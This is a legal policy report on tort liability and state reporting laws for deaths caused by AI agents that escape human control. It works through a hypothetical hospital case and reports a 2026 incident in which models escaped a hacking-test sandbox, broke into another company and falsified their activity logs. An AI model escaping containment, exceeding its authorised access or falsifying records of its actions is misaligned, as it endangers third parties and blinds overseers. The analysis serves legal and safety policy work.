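# Liability for death and injury caused by AI models that escape human control

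## What loss of control means and how liability for injury works

Liability for injury, which lawyers call tort law, determines when one person must pay for harm to another. In the United States, it is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case. Companies now sell AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and such a system may do something its makers did not want and could not immediately stop. If it kills someone and the family sues, a court will have to apply rules made for accidents involving careless drivers and exploding bottles.

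The AI systems this report covers run on foundation models. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Until recently, most commercial models could do only one kind of task, such as driving a car or diagnosing a disease. Developers train a foundation model on very broad data, including much of the text on the internet, and the same model can work as a chatbot, a programmer or a research assistant. An agent is a model with the tools to plan and act on its own, for instance by running code. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more computation than a legal threshold, usually 10^26 operations. The developer trains the model, and the deployer uses it or offers it to others. One company can be both.

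### The hospital example

Laws are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. Suppose an agent built on a frontier model leaves its test environment and runs on outside computers for nine days before anyone can stop it. In that time it disrupts a hospital's systems, and three patients die. In a variant, 120 people die and the other facts stay the same.

The accident is hypothetical. Politico reported that OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models in July 2026 (*House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026), but no death from a model that escaped control in this way is publicly known. The scenario does not specify how the agent escapes. The two death tolls show whether a rule depends on the size of the harm, and the nine days show whether it matters that people eventually regained control.

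### Definitions of loss of control

For an injury claim, loss of control means that a model is acting outside the direction of those responsible for it and they cannot immediately stop or correct it. The hospital agent meets this definition. The published definitions differ from this one, mostly because they were written for catastrophe planning or regulation rather than lawsuits.

The best-known definition of loss of control comes from the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts. The 2025 edition defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February of that year, replaced that phrase with a requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which appeared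 in August, keeps the older phrase. The two wordings could give different answers in the hospital case. The engineers may well have seen no clear path to stopping the agent on the fourth day, but they had found one by the tenth, so the answer under the older wording depends on the day. The newer wording makes it depend on how costly it was to regain control. A clean-up by ordinary security staff would probably fall short of "extremely costly", however many patients had died, because only the cost of regaining control counts.

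Charlotte Stix, Annika Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, preferred grades to a single line (*The Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025). They went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then plotted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Three grades came out of this:

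- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its ceiling is about $1.4 billion in losses, an inflation-adjusted version of a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
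- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

The hospital example is hard to classify. For the three deaths in the basic case to reach $1.4 billion, each would have to be valued at about $467 million. For the 120 deaths in the variant, the figure is $11.7 million, close to what US agencies assign to a statistical life when they weigh safety rules. By severity, then, the basic case is a deviation and the variant is near the border. But nine days at large is hardly "easy to contain". The graph has no place for an event that is hard to stop but does modest damage, because Stix and colleagues found persistence too difficult to price separately and used the same dollar estimate for both axes. They do warn that none of their boundaries is exact.

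The most severe grade of loss of control hardly matters for liability, because extinction would leave no one to sue and no court to hear the case. Injury law can help only with events that Stix and colleagues would call bounded loss of control or would not call loss of control at all.

At the other extreme stands a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" has seven alternatives, any one of which is enough. An AI system:

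- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from its designers' or operators' rules;
- alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms; or
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last of these mentions harm, and none depends on whether anyone can regain control. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that answers in French after a user asked for English. The hospital agent meets the definition on the first day, before it has done anything to the hospital. The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter, a bill-tracking site, listed no further action as of June 2026.

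The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls somewhere in between. It covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and does not require the loss of control to last. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include trivial cases, because the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with a significant impact on the Union market.

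*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), by contrast, treats partial loss of control as commonplace in any complex system, and as recoverable if the surrounding systems can absorb the failure and rebuild. This shifts some of the attention from the agent to the hospital, because the number of deaths may depend on whether the hospital had working backups and whether its staff could treat patients without computers. A defendant's lawyers would certainly raise this point.

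### Regaining control and undoing the harm

Whether people can regain control of an AI system is a separate question from whether they can undo the harm it did. Discussions of loss of control often conflate the two, perhaps because people can do neither in the worst scenarios.

In the hospital example, people regain control on the ninth day, but the patients' deaths cannot be undone. In other cases, the harm can be undone even if people never regain control. For example, a copy of a model might run on rented servers that nobody can trace, and so far have only run up charges on a stranger's account. The bank can refund the charges, though the developer may never get the copy back. In milder cases, people can both regain control and undo the harm. Stix and colleagues mention OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Operator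 was easy to stop, and a purchase can usually be returned.

Their measure of persistence concerns only stopping an incident, which they compare to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Ross Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates the stages more fully. Containment halts the incident, for example by cutting off computers, networks or power. Threat neutralisation removes the system so that it does not restart from a dormant copy once containment ends. Recovery repairs the damage. At the hospital, responders would disconnect the outside computers, then search for copies, then restore the patient records, but none of these steps would help the three patients.

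Gruetzemacher also points out that containment can itself cause harm, since cutting the power may shut off life support. A patient might therefore die from the effort to stop the agent rather than from the agent's own actions, which would complicate a lawsuit considerably.

Injury law deals mainly with harm that has already happened, and courts award money because they usually have no better remedy. Whether control can be recovered matters indirectly. Suppose the developer could have stopped the agent on the third day but hesitated until the ninth. Even if nobody was to blame for the escape, the delay may itself be a fault, and the families of patients who died in the last six days could sue over it.

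### What the families must prove

The ordinary claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists the usual elements: a duty, a breach of that duty, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury.

Duty is probably the easiest of these for the families to prove. The patients had no contract with the AI developer, but the duty doesn't require one. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Breach depends on whether the developer isolated the test properly, watched the agent while it ran, and acted quickly once it escaped. Death is plainly an injury in law. The hospital's claim for income lost from cancelled operations is weaker, because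 courts are reluctant to award purely financial losses in negligence.

Causation has two parts. The families must show that the patient would have lived but for the breach, which may be difficult if the patient was already in intensive care. They must also show proximate cause, meaning that the link between the breach and the death was direct enough to justify holding the defendant liable. Defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated, so a developer might argue that nobody could have predicted this agent reaching this hospital.

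Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand and of rubble from someone's dynamite. The owner and the blaster are liable because the law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous. If a court put the testing of frontier agents in the same class, the families would not have to show that the developer had isolated the test carelessly, but they would still have to prove causation.

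Product liability is a more specialised form of strict liability. The claimant must show that a commercial seller sold a product that was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. One reason courts give for the rule is that a business is often better able than an injured customer to bear the loss or insure against it.

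Product liability might not cover the hospital example, since the agent was still in testing and perhaps nobody had sold it. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability would not cover harm from a developer's internal use of a model, and that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. In his reading, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

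These elements are the same whether three people die or 120, though a court may expect more care from a company whose work could foreseeably kill many people. The defendants may include the developer, a separate deployer and conceivably the hospital itself. Where joint and several liability applies, a family can collect the whole sum from any defendant found liable, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. If one of them is bankrupt, the family can still seek the full amount from the others.

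### What a wrongful death claim pays

At this point the injured person is dead, and the claim passes to others. In California two claims can follow.

The family's own claim is for wrongful death. Under section 377.60 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, the surviving spouse or domestic partner and the children can bring it, or, if there are no surviving descendants, those who would inherit. Some dependants, such as stepchildren, can qualify too. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3921. Wrongful Death (Death of an Adult)* (2025), the standard instruction to juries, lists what they may award: the financial support and gifts the dead person would have provided, funeral costs, the value of household services, and the loss of love, companionship and guidance. Jurors must leave out the family's grief and the dead person's suffering. State law also bars punitive damages, which are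 added to compensation to punish the defendant, unless a court has convicted the defendant of felony homicide for the death.

The estate's claim, known as a survival claim, covers what the patient lost before dying. Under *CACI No. 3919. Survival Damages* (2019), that can include medical bills, lost pay, and pain and suffering, but not damages for the years of life the patient lost.

These rules can lead to very different damages for deaths in the same ward. If a 45-year-old patient would have given her family $40,000 a year for another 20 years, the lost support totals $800,000. A court reduces future support to its present value, which is about $595,000 at an interest rate of 3%. The family of a retired man of 82 who supported nobody would receive nothing for lost financial support, and jurors may consider his poor health when they estimate how long he would have lived. His children can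 still claim for lost companionship in California. They would recover less in New York, where the statute on the *Amount of recovery* provides for "pecuniary injuries", meaning financial ones, along with medical and funeral expenses. A New York Assembly bill of May 2026 proposes to amend the law on wrongful death damages.

The calculation of damages does not depend on how long the agent was loose or whether anyone caught it. More deaths raise the total only by adding claims. An incident that kills 120 people produces 40 times as many claims as one that kills three, and total damages might be roughly 40 times as large, but no family receives more because other families also lost someone.

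### Compensation, penalties and reports

Damages go to the people who suffered the loss, while a penalty goes to the state, and a developer can owe one without having hurt anybody. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for example, developers of the largest models would have to take part in a federal testing programme, and one that refused, or that released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The fine would depend on how many days the violation lasted, not on how long a model was out of control or how many people it killed. A developer that had joined the programme and still lost control of its agent would owe nothing under the bill. The victims' families would receive nothing under it either, because it gives injured people no right to sue for themselves (a "private right of action"). They would have to rely on state tort law.

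A duty to report only requires the developer to provide information. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including certain injuries from loss of control. Filing a report does not compensate anyone or settle whether the developer was at fault, although the report could be useful to a family's lawyers.

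## State laws that make injury from loss of control a reportable incident

Three US states have passed laws requiring the developer of a frontier model to tell the government when loss of control of that model injures someone. California passed the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archive copy of the full text. New York passed its own law in 2025, then replaced it with the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose text is much closer to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The laws share long identical passages, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single "core regulatory template". As of December 2026, only California's act is in force.

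The acts place these duties on developers, not on hospitals or on deployers that only use someone else's model. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a frontier model, and computation used for later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only the large ones must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

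### The four kinds of critical safety incident

All three acts use the term "critical safety incident" for the same four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury; or
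- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The third event matters most for injury claims, and it covers the hospital example. One injury is enough, and it need not be serious, since the acts use "bodily injury" here and "serious injury" elsewhere. A broken wrist would presumably qualify. Property damage does not count under this heading, however large, so an agent that wiped every billing record in the hospital without harming a patient would not trigger it.

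None of the three acts defines "loss of control", although all of them define "property" as "tangible or intangible property". The closest guidance is a legislative finding in SB 53, which lists loss of control among the dangers that could arise from "malicious uses and malfunctions". New York's legislature kept the finding but cut the list of dangers, and the Illinois act has no findings.

Under the ordinary meaning of the acts' wording, the hospital agent was out of control on the first day. A developer that did not want to report might rely instead on the stricter wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which the escape might not qualify. That argument looks weak, because nothing in the acts suggests that control must be lost for good or for any minimum time, and a developer with a few days to file a report can't wait to see whether control comes back.

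It is unclear whether loss of control includes cases where the developer could still shut the model down. Suppose a chatbot ignores its safety training and tells a user to take a lethal dose of a medicine, and the user dies. On a broad reading, this is loss of control causing death, because the model did something its developer had tried to prevent. On a narrower reading, which fits the ordinary sense of the phrase better, it is a faulty answer, because the developer could have shut the model down at any moment. The acts also leave open whose control matters. Their definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model evading "its frontier developer or user", but the incident category names nobody. If a hospital's staff lost control of an agent that the developer could still have stopped, the developer might have to report the resulting injury.

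### Catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" has a much higher threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of SB 53 set an even higher threshold of more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

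The term "catastrophic risk" mainly affects what developers must do before any accident happens. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they deal with catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. A developer that thinks its agent could plausibly kill three people, but not 51, has nothing to assess under these provisions, although it would have to report the three deaths if they happened.

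In the hospital example, the developer files the same form whether three people die or a hundred and twenty. Either number is reportable as loss of control causing death, and a hundred and twenty deaths are probably also reportable as the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.

Three exclusions narrow the definition of catastrophic risk:

- Information that a model provides does not count if people could get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This matters for weapons recipes and hardly at all for escaped agents.
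- Lawful activity of the federal government does not count, which would take out, for instance, a lawful military operation that used a frontier model.
- Harm that a model causes in combination with other software does not count if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

A developer might try the last of these in the hospital case by blaming the hospital's old and fragile record system. That argument would fail if the agent broke into the system and brought it down, because the agent would have contributed materially even if the software was poor. It might succeed if the system would have crashed that night anyway. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage under any of the acts.

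These exclusions apply only to catastrophic risk and, read literally, do not affect the separate category of loss of control causing death or injury. If a frontier model escaped during a lawful federal operation and killed a bystander, its developer would still have to report the incident to the state. However, California's act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal body.

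### Deadlines, penalties and audits

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The Illinois act takes effect a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*), though some of its main duties start after that.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
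|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
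| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who seeks the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |

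The penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must report a death but faces no such fine if it fails to do so. Few companies with revenue below $500 million can afford that much computation, though a well-funded start-up could.

A large developer violates these acts by failing to publish a required document, making a false or misleading statement about its risks, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. Causing a death is not itself a violation. The penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to the cap. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

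Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, as the law firm Skadden pointed out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the act's framework and transparency requirements and give the reasons for them. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

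### When the hospital case becomes reportable

The deadlines can start days after an escape begins. Suppose the first of the three patients dies on the fourth day of the escape and the developer learns of the death at once. Before then, no one has been hurt, so the escape is not loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". It could be reportable earlier only if the agent had deceived the developer in a way that met the test for the fourth kind of incident.

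The 24-hour warning has the same limitation, because it applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that saw its agent moving towards a hospital on the second day would usually have no duty under these acts to warn anyone. After the first death, it would have until the fifth day to alert the police or another suitable authority. A warning then might still save the other two patients, for instance if it led the hospital to disconnect its network.

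The full report would be due on the seventh day in New York or Illinois, while the agent was still outside human control, and on the nineteenth day in California, ten days after people had regained control. In practice, all of these dates could be later, because a developer may not know for weeks that a death in an intensive care ward was connected to its agent.

### Whether families can sue, and what they can use as evidence

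The New York and Illinois acts say they create no private right of action, so a victim's family cannot sue a developer simply for breaking them. California's SB 53 does not say this about incidents, but it allows only the Attorney General to sue for the penalty. The legislature also provided for private suits where it wanted them, by letting employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger sue and recover legal fees. A family that sued directly under SB 53 would therefore probably lose.

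The acts preserve ordinary injury claims. Each has a clause providing that its duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". None of the acts makes compliance a defence, so a developer that filed every document on time could still lose a negligence suit.

A breach of the acts could help the families prove negligence, because courts often let an injured person rely on the breach of a safety statute to show it. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code, for example, presumes negligence if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of event, and the victim was one of the people it was meant to protect. For now, one can only judge from the texts how courts would apply such rules to the frontier acts.

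How much a violation would help the families depends on which duty the developer broke. A late report to the Office of Emergency Services would be nearly useless to them, since a form due on the nineteenth day could not have saved anyone. A missing 24-hour warning would be better evidence, at least for patients who died after the fifth day. A broken promise in the developer's own framework would be the best evidence. If a large developer had published a commitment to run hacking tests only on isolated machines, and then connected one to the internet, it would have violated the act in a way that led directly to the escape. Because such promises can be used against them, companies have a reason to promise as little as they can.

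The developer would argue that these are disclosure laws, meant to inform officials and not to protect patients. That argument has some support, because the California and New York legislatures said their intent was "to create more transparency". But in the same sentence they said that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and the families' lawyers would quote that part. Even a judge who refused to presume negligence might let jurors hear about the breach and decide how much weight to give it.

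The incident report could be even more valuable. It must give the date, a short description and "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident". A developer reporting the hospital deaths would have to explain in writing why it believed loss of control of its model had caused a death. Causation may be the hardest thing for the families to prove, and the developer would have conceded much of it in the report. Careful lawyers would draft the report with this in mind, and the developer can amend it later. New York's act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible, so a developer could report the deaths there and still blame the hospital.

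All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a family cannot get a copy through a records request. The states will publish only anonymous, combined figures, starting in California in 2027. However, none of the acts bars the use of incident reports in court. A family could sue and then demand the report from the developer, which might ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential. The family could also ask for the unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents, which the developer must keep for five years.

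### From SB 1047 to disclosure

California's legislature had first passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut their models down. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty where a violation caused death or bodily harm, among other things. The cap for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the first penalty could have reached $10 million.

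Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", according to a September 2026 article on the local news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by KQED, he objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it. Newsom's objection to the earlier bill also applies to SB 53, which covers only models trained with a very large amount of computation.

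Legislators then narrowed SB 53 further to meet objections. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, describes the changes. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. Anthropic supported the bill, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it.

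The main argument for disclosure is that legislators do not yet know enough to write good safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Requiring companies to reveal what they know should produce the evidence for better rules later. Wiener's office argued more modestly, in a press release, that the leading developers had already promised to test their models and publish safety protocols, and that SB 53 made those promises binding on them and their competitors.

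Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In September 2026, for example, an outside advocacy group, the Midas Project, brought a possible violation to light. The group said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including for loss of control, that it had committed to publish (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). If that is right, OpenAI may have broken the law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

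The requirement of actual injury has drawn the most criticism. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into another company, Hugging Face. An official of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. No one had been hurt, so it did not count as loss of control causing injury. KQED also attributed the result to an exemption for safety evaluations, but that exemption covers only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The research group METR later found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer, but for it to be reportable, the state would also have had to conclude that it showed a materially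 increased catastrophic risk.

This result is hard to reconcile with the "evidence dilemma" argument. If reporting is meant to let officials learn about dangers before they become disasters, they need to hear about escapes that hurt nobody. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement. The European Union also has a reporting duty for "serious incidents". An Illinois bill, SB 3444, deals with liability for mass casualties.

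Wiener now believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. It is less clear that the bill would have helped the families in the hospital example much. Its penalties, too, would have gone to the state. Its shutdown requirement covered models under the developer's control, and an agent running on other people's computers is arguably no longer under that control. The bill's yearly audits might have helped more. If an outside auditor had warned the developer months earlier that its test environment was easy to escape, the families would have strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Illinois will start requiring audits in 2028, but auditors will check whether a developer complies with the act and with the developer's own framework, so they may not mention a weakness in the test environment if the framework contains no commitment about it.

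## Negligence when an AI system acts on its own

The reporting laws leave compensation to ordinary tort law, so the families in the hospital example would most likely sue the developer for negligence. No court has ruled on a death like this, so the families' lawyers would have to argue from cases about prescription drugs, stolen anthrax and a sailor lost overboard. Suppose that the developer was testing how well its agent could hack, on machines with a route to the internet that nobody had closed.

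### The duty to strangers

The patients were strangers to the developer, but the general duty of reasonable care protects them too. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) conclude that this duty applies to AI developers by default, even if no legislature ever passes a law about AI. The duty covers internal tests as well as products on sale. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think a company could plausibly be liable in a similar case, where its researchers ask a model to write a computer worm to test the model's abilities, and the worm slips through a gap in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines.

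The developer's best argument against a duty would be that liability would be too large. Judges occasionally rule that a whole class of defendants owes no duty because liability would burden the community too much. For example, California's Supreme Court held in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) that employers owe no duty to stop workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their households. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability seems unfair, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. A bigger disaster can therefore give the defendant a better argument. The argument would probably fail here, since even 120 deaths at one hospital would lead to a definite number of claims.

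### Reasonable care in testing and containment

The jury would decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done. According to the RAND primer, if most companies take a certain precaution, leaving it out is strong evidence of negligence. If other developers run hacking tests only on isolated machines, the open route to the internet may be enough for the families to prove carelessness. If nobody isolates such tests, industry custom favours the developer, though a court can still find a whole industry careless, as a federal appeals court did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios.

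Reasonable care also includes being ready to stop the agent. When the foreseeable harm includes deaths, which are irreversible, it is a poor answer for a developer to say that it could have regained control eventually. For example, a shutdown plan that takes nine days does not protect a patient who dies on the fourth day.

The families may have trouble proving any of this, because the evidence is inside the company and many of the qualified experts have worked for AI developers or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan proposes to help such claimants by extending *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets jurors infer carelessness from the accident itself. One version of the doctrine requires that the thing that caused the injury was under the defendant's "exclusive control", which is hard to apply to an agent that has escaped. Another requires that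 such accidents ordinarily happen because defendants of this kind were negligent. Under his proposal, a claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. Conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, would be one sign of a malfunction. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Neither version is established law for AI models.

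Suppose instead that the developer took every known precaution and the agent still escaped. Weil argues that negligence law cannot cover this case, because a court has to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead at all can be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan seems right about the doctrine, but the families might still lose on the facts. The developer would tell the jury that it ran the test to discover dangerous abilities before release, and that skipping it would have been more careless.

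### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The harm must also have been foreseeable, and an agent's path is hard to predict. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a Stanford University paper on harm by AI agents, describes one solution and credits it to the legal scholar Anat Lior. Under this approach, failures of alignment, in which a model does things its makers did not want, are foreseeable as a class even if no particular failure is. The harm would count as foreseeable if a careful developer would have expected an escaped hacking agent to break into computers that people depend on, even if nobody predicted that this agent would reach this hospital. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but thinks it does little to help divide fault when several parties contributed to the harm.

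How generally to describe the risk is partly a matter of judgment, and courts have chosen both broad and narrow descriptions. The RAND primer, discussing people who misuse a model, notes that public debate about a risk and leading developers' precautions against it suggest that the risk was foreseeable, while the fact that it has never materialised suggests the opposite. For escapes, the second argument became much weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. A large developer's safety framework would also weaken any claim that an escape was unforeseeable, because California requires the framework to address models that evade control.

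The developer could still argue that data theft was foreseeable but deaths were not, since the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. A jury would probably reject this argument, because for years criminals have disrupted hospitals by attacking their computers, and anyone who builds a hacking agent knows that.

### Proving that the carelessness caused the deaths

The families must show that the patients would not have died without the developer's carelessness. Showing that the developer was careless and that its agent killed the patients is not enough. If the developer was careless in leaving the internet connection open, this is easy to show, because the agent could not have escaped without it. If the developer carelessly skipped a week of safety testing, the families must show that the extra week would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have changed something. Weil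 argues that this may be hard to prove because AI models are so opaque.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the wider claim that AI's unpredictability defeats causation. He attributes the claim to "technological exceptionalism", the habit of assuming that a new technology is uniquely disruptive. He compares AI cases to medical malpractice cases, which courts have found ways to decide even though it is often uncertain whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. The comparison fits this case especially well because some of the patients may have been so ill that they would have died even if every computer had been working.

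Courts also relax the rules of proof when the defendant's carelessness caused the uncertainty or was glaring. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan also cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), which is closer to the nine-day delay. A ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could prove that a search would have found him, yet the court made the defendant pay full damages. If the developer could have tried to stop the agent on the third day and did not, the families of patients who died later would rely on *Gardner*. They could not count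 on the same result, because judges have discretion over whether to relax the rules and usually do so after strong proof of carelessness.

### The agent's conduct as a superseding cause

When a third person's deliberate act comes between the defendant's carelessness and the injury, the defendant can argue that the act is a "superseding cause", which breaks the chain of causation. According to Kowert's *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, some AI developers were already acting by 2017 as though this doctrine would protect them. The developer in the hospital case might argue that the agent chose to attack the hospital, much as a burglar chooses a house.

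But the agent is not a legal person, and a court could treat its behaviour as the way the developer's carelessness caused the harm. Even treating the agent as a person would not help the developer much. Judges often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law. Under section 449, if the likelihood that someone will do a harmful thing is what makes the defendant's conduct careless, the defendant remains liable when they do it. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to anthrax, recognising that those who hold it must guard against its theft and use in a killing. A developer isolates a hacking agent because it might hack somebody, so an attack on an outsider is the danger that made it careless to leave the connection open.

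The case would be harder if a human wrongdoer were involved, such as a disgruntled engineer who opened the connection on purpose or a thief who copied the model. The result might then depend on the state. According to the RAND primer, most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling a foreseeable wrong, but some require the wrong to have been especially foreseeable. Some refuse liability even when it was, as several states have done for gun makers.

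### California's ban on the autonomy defence

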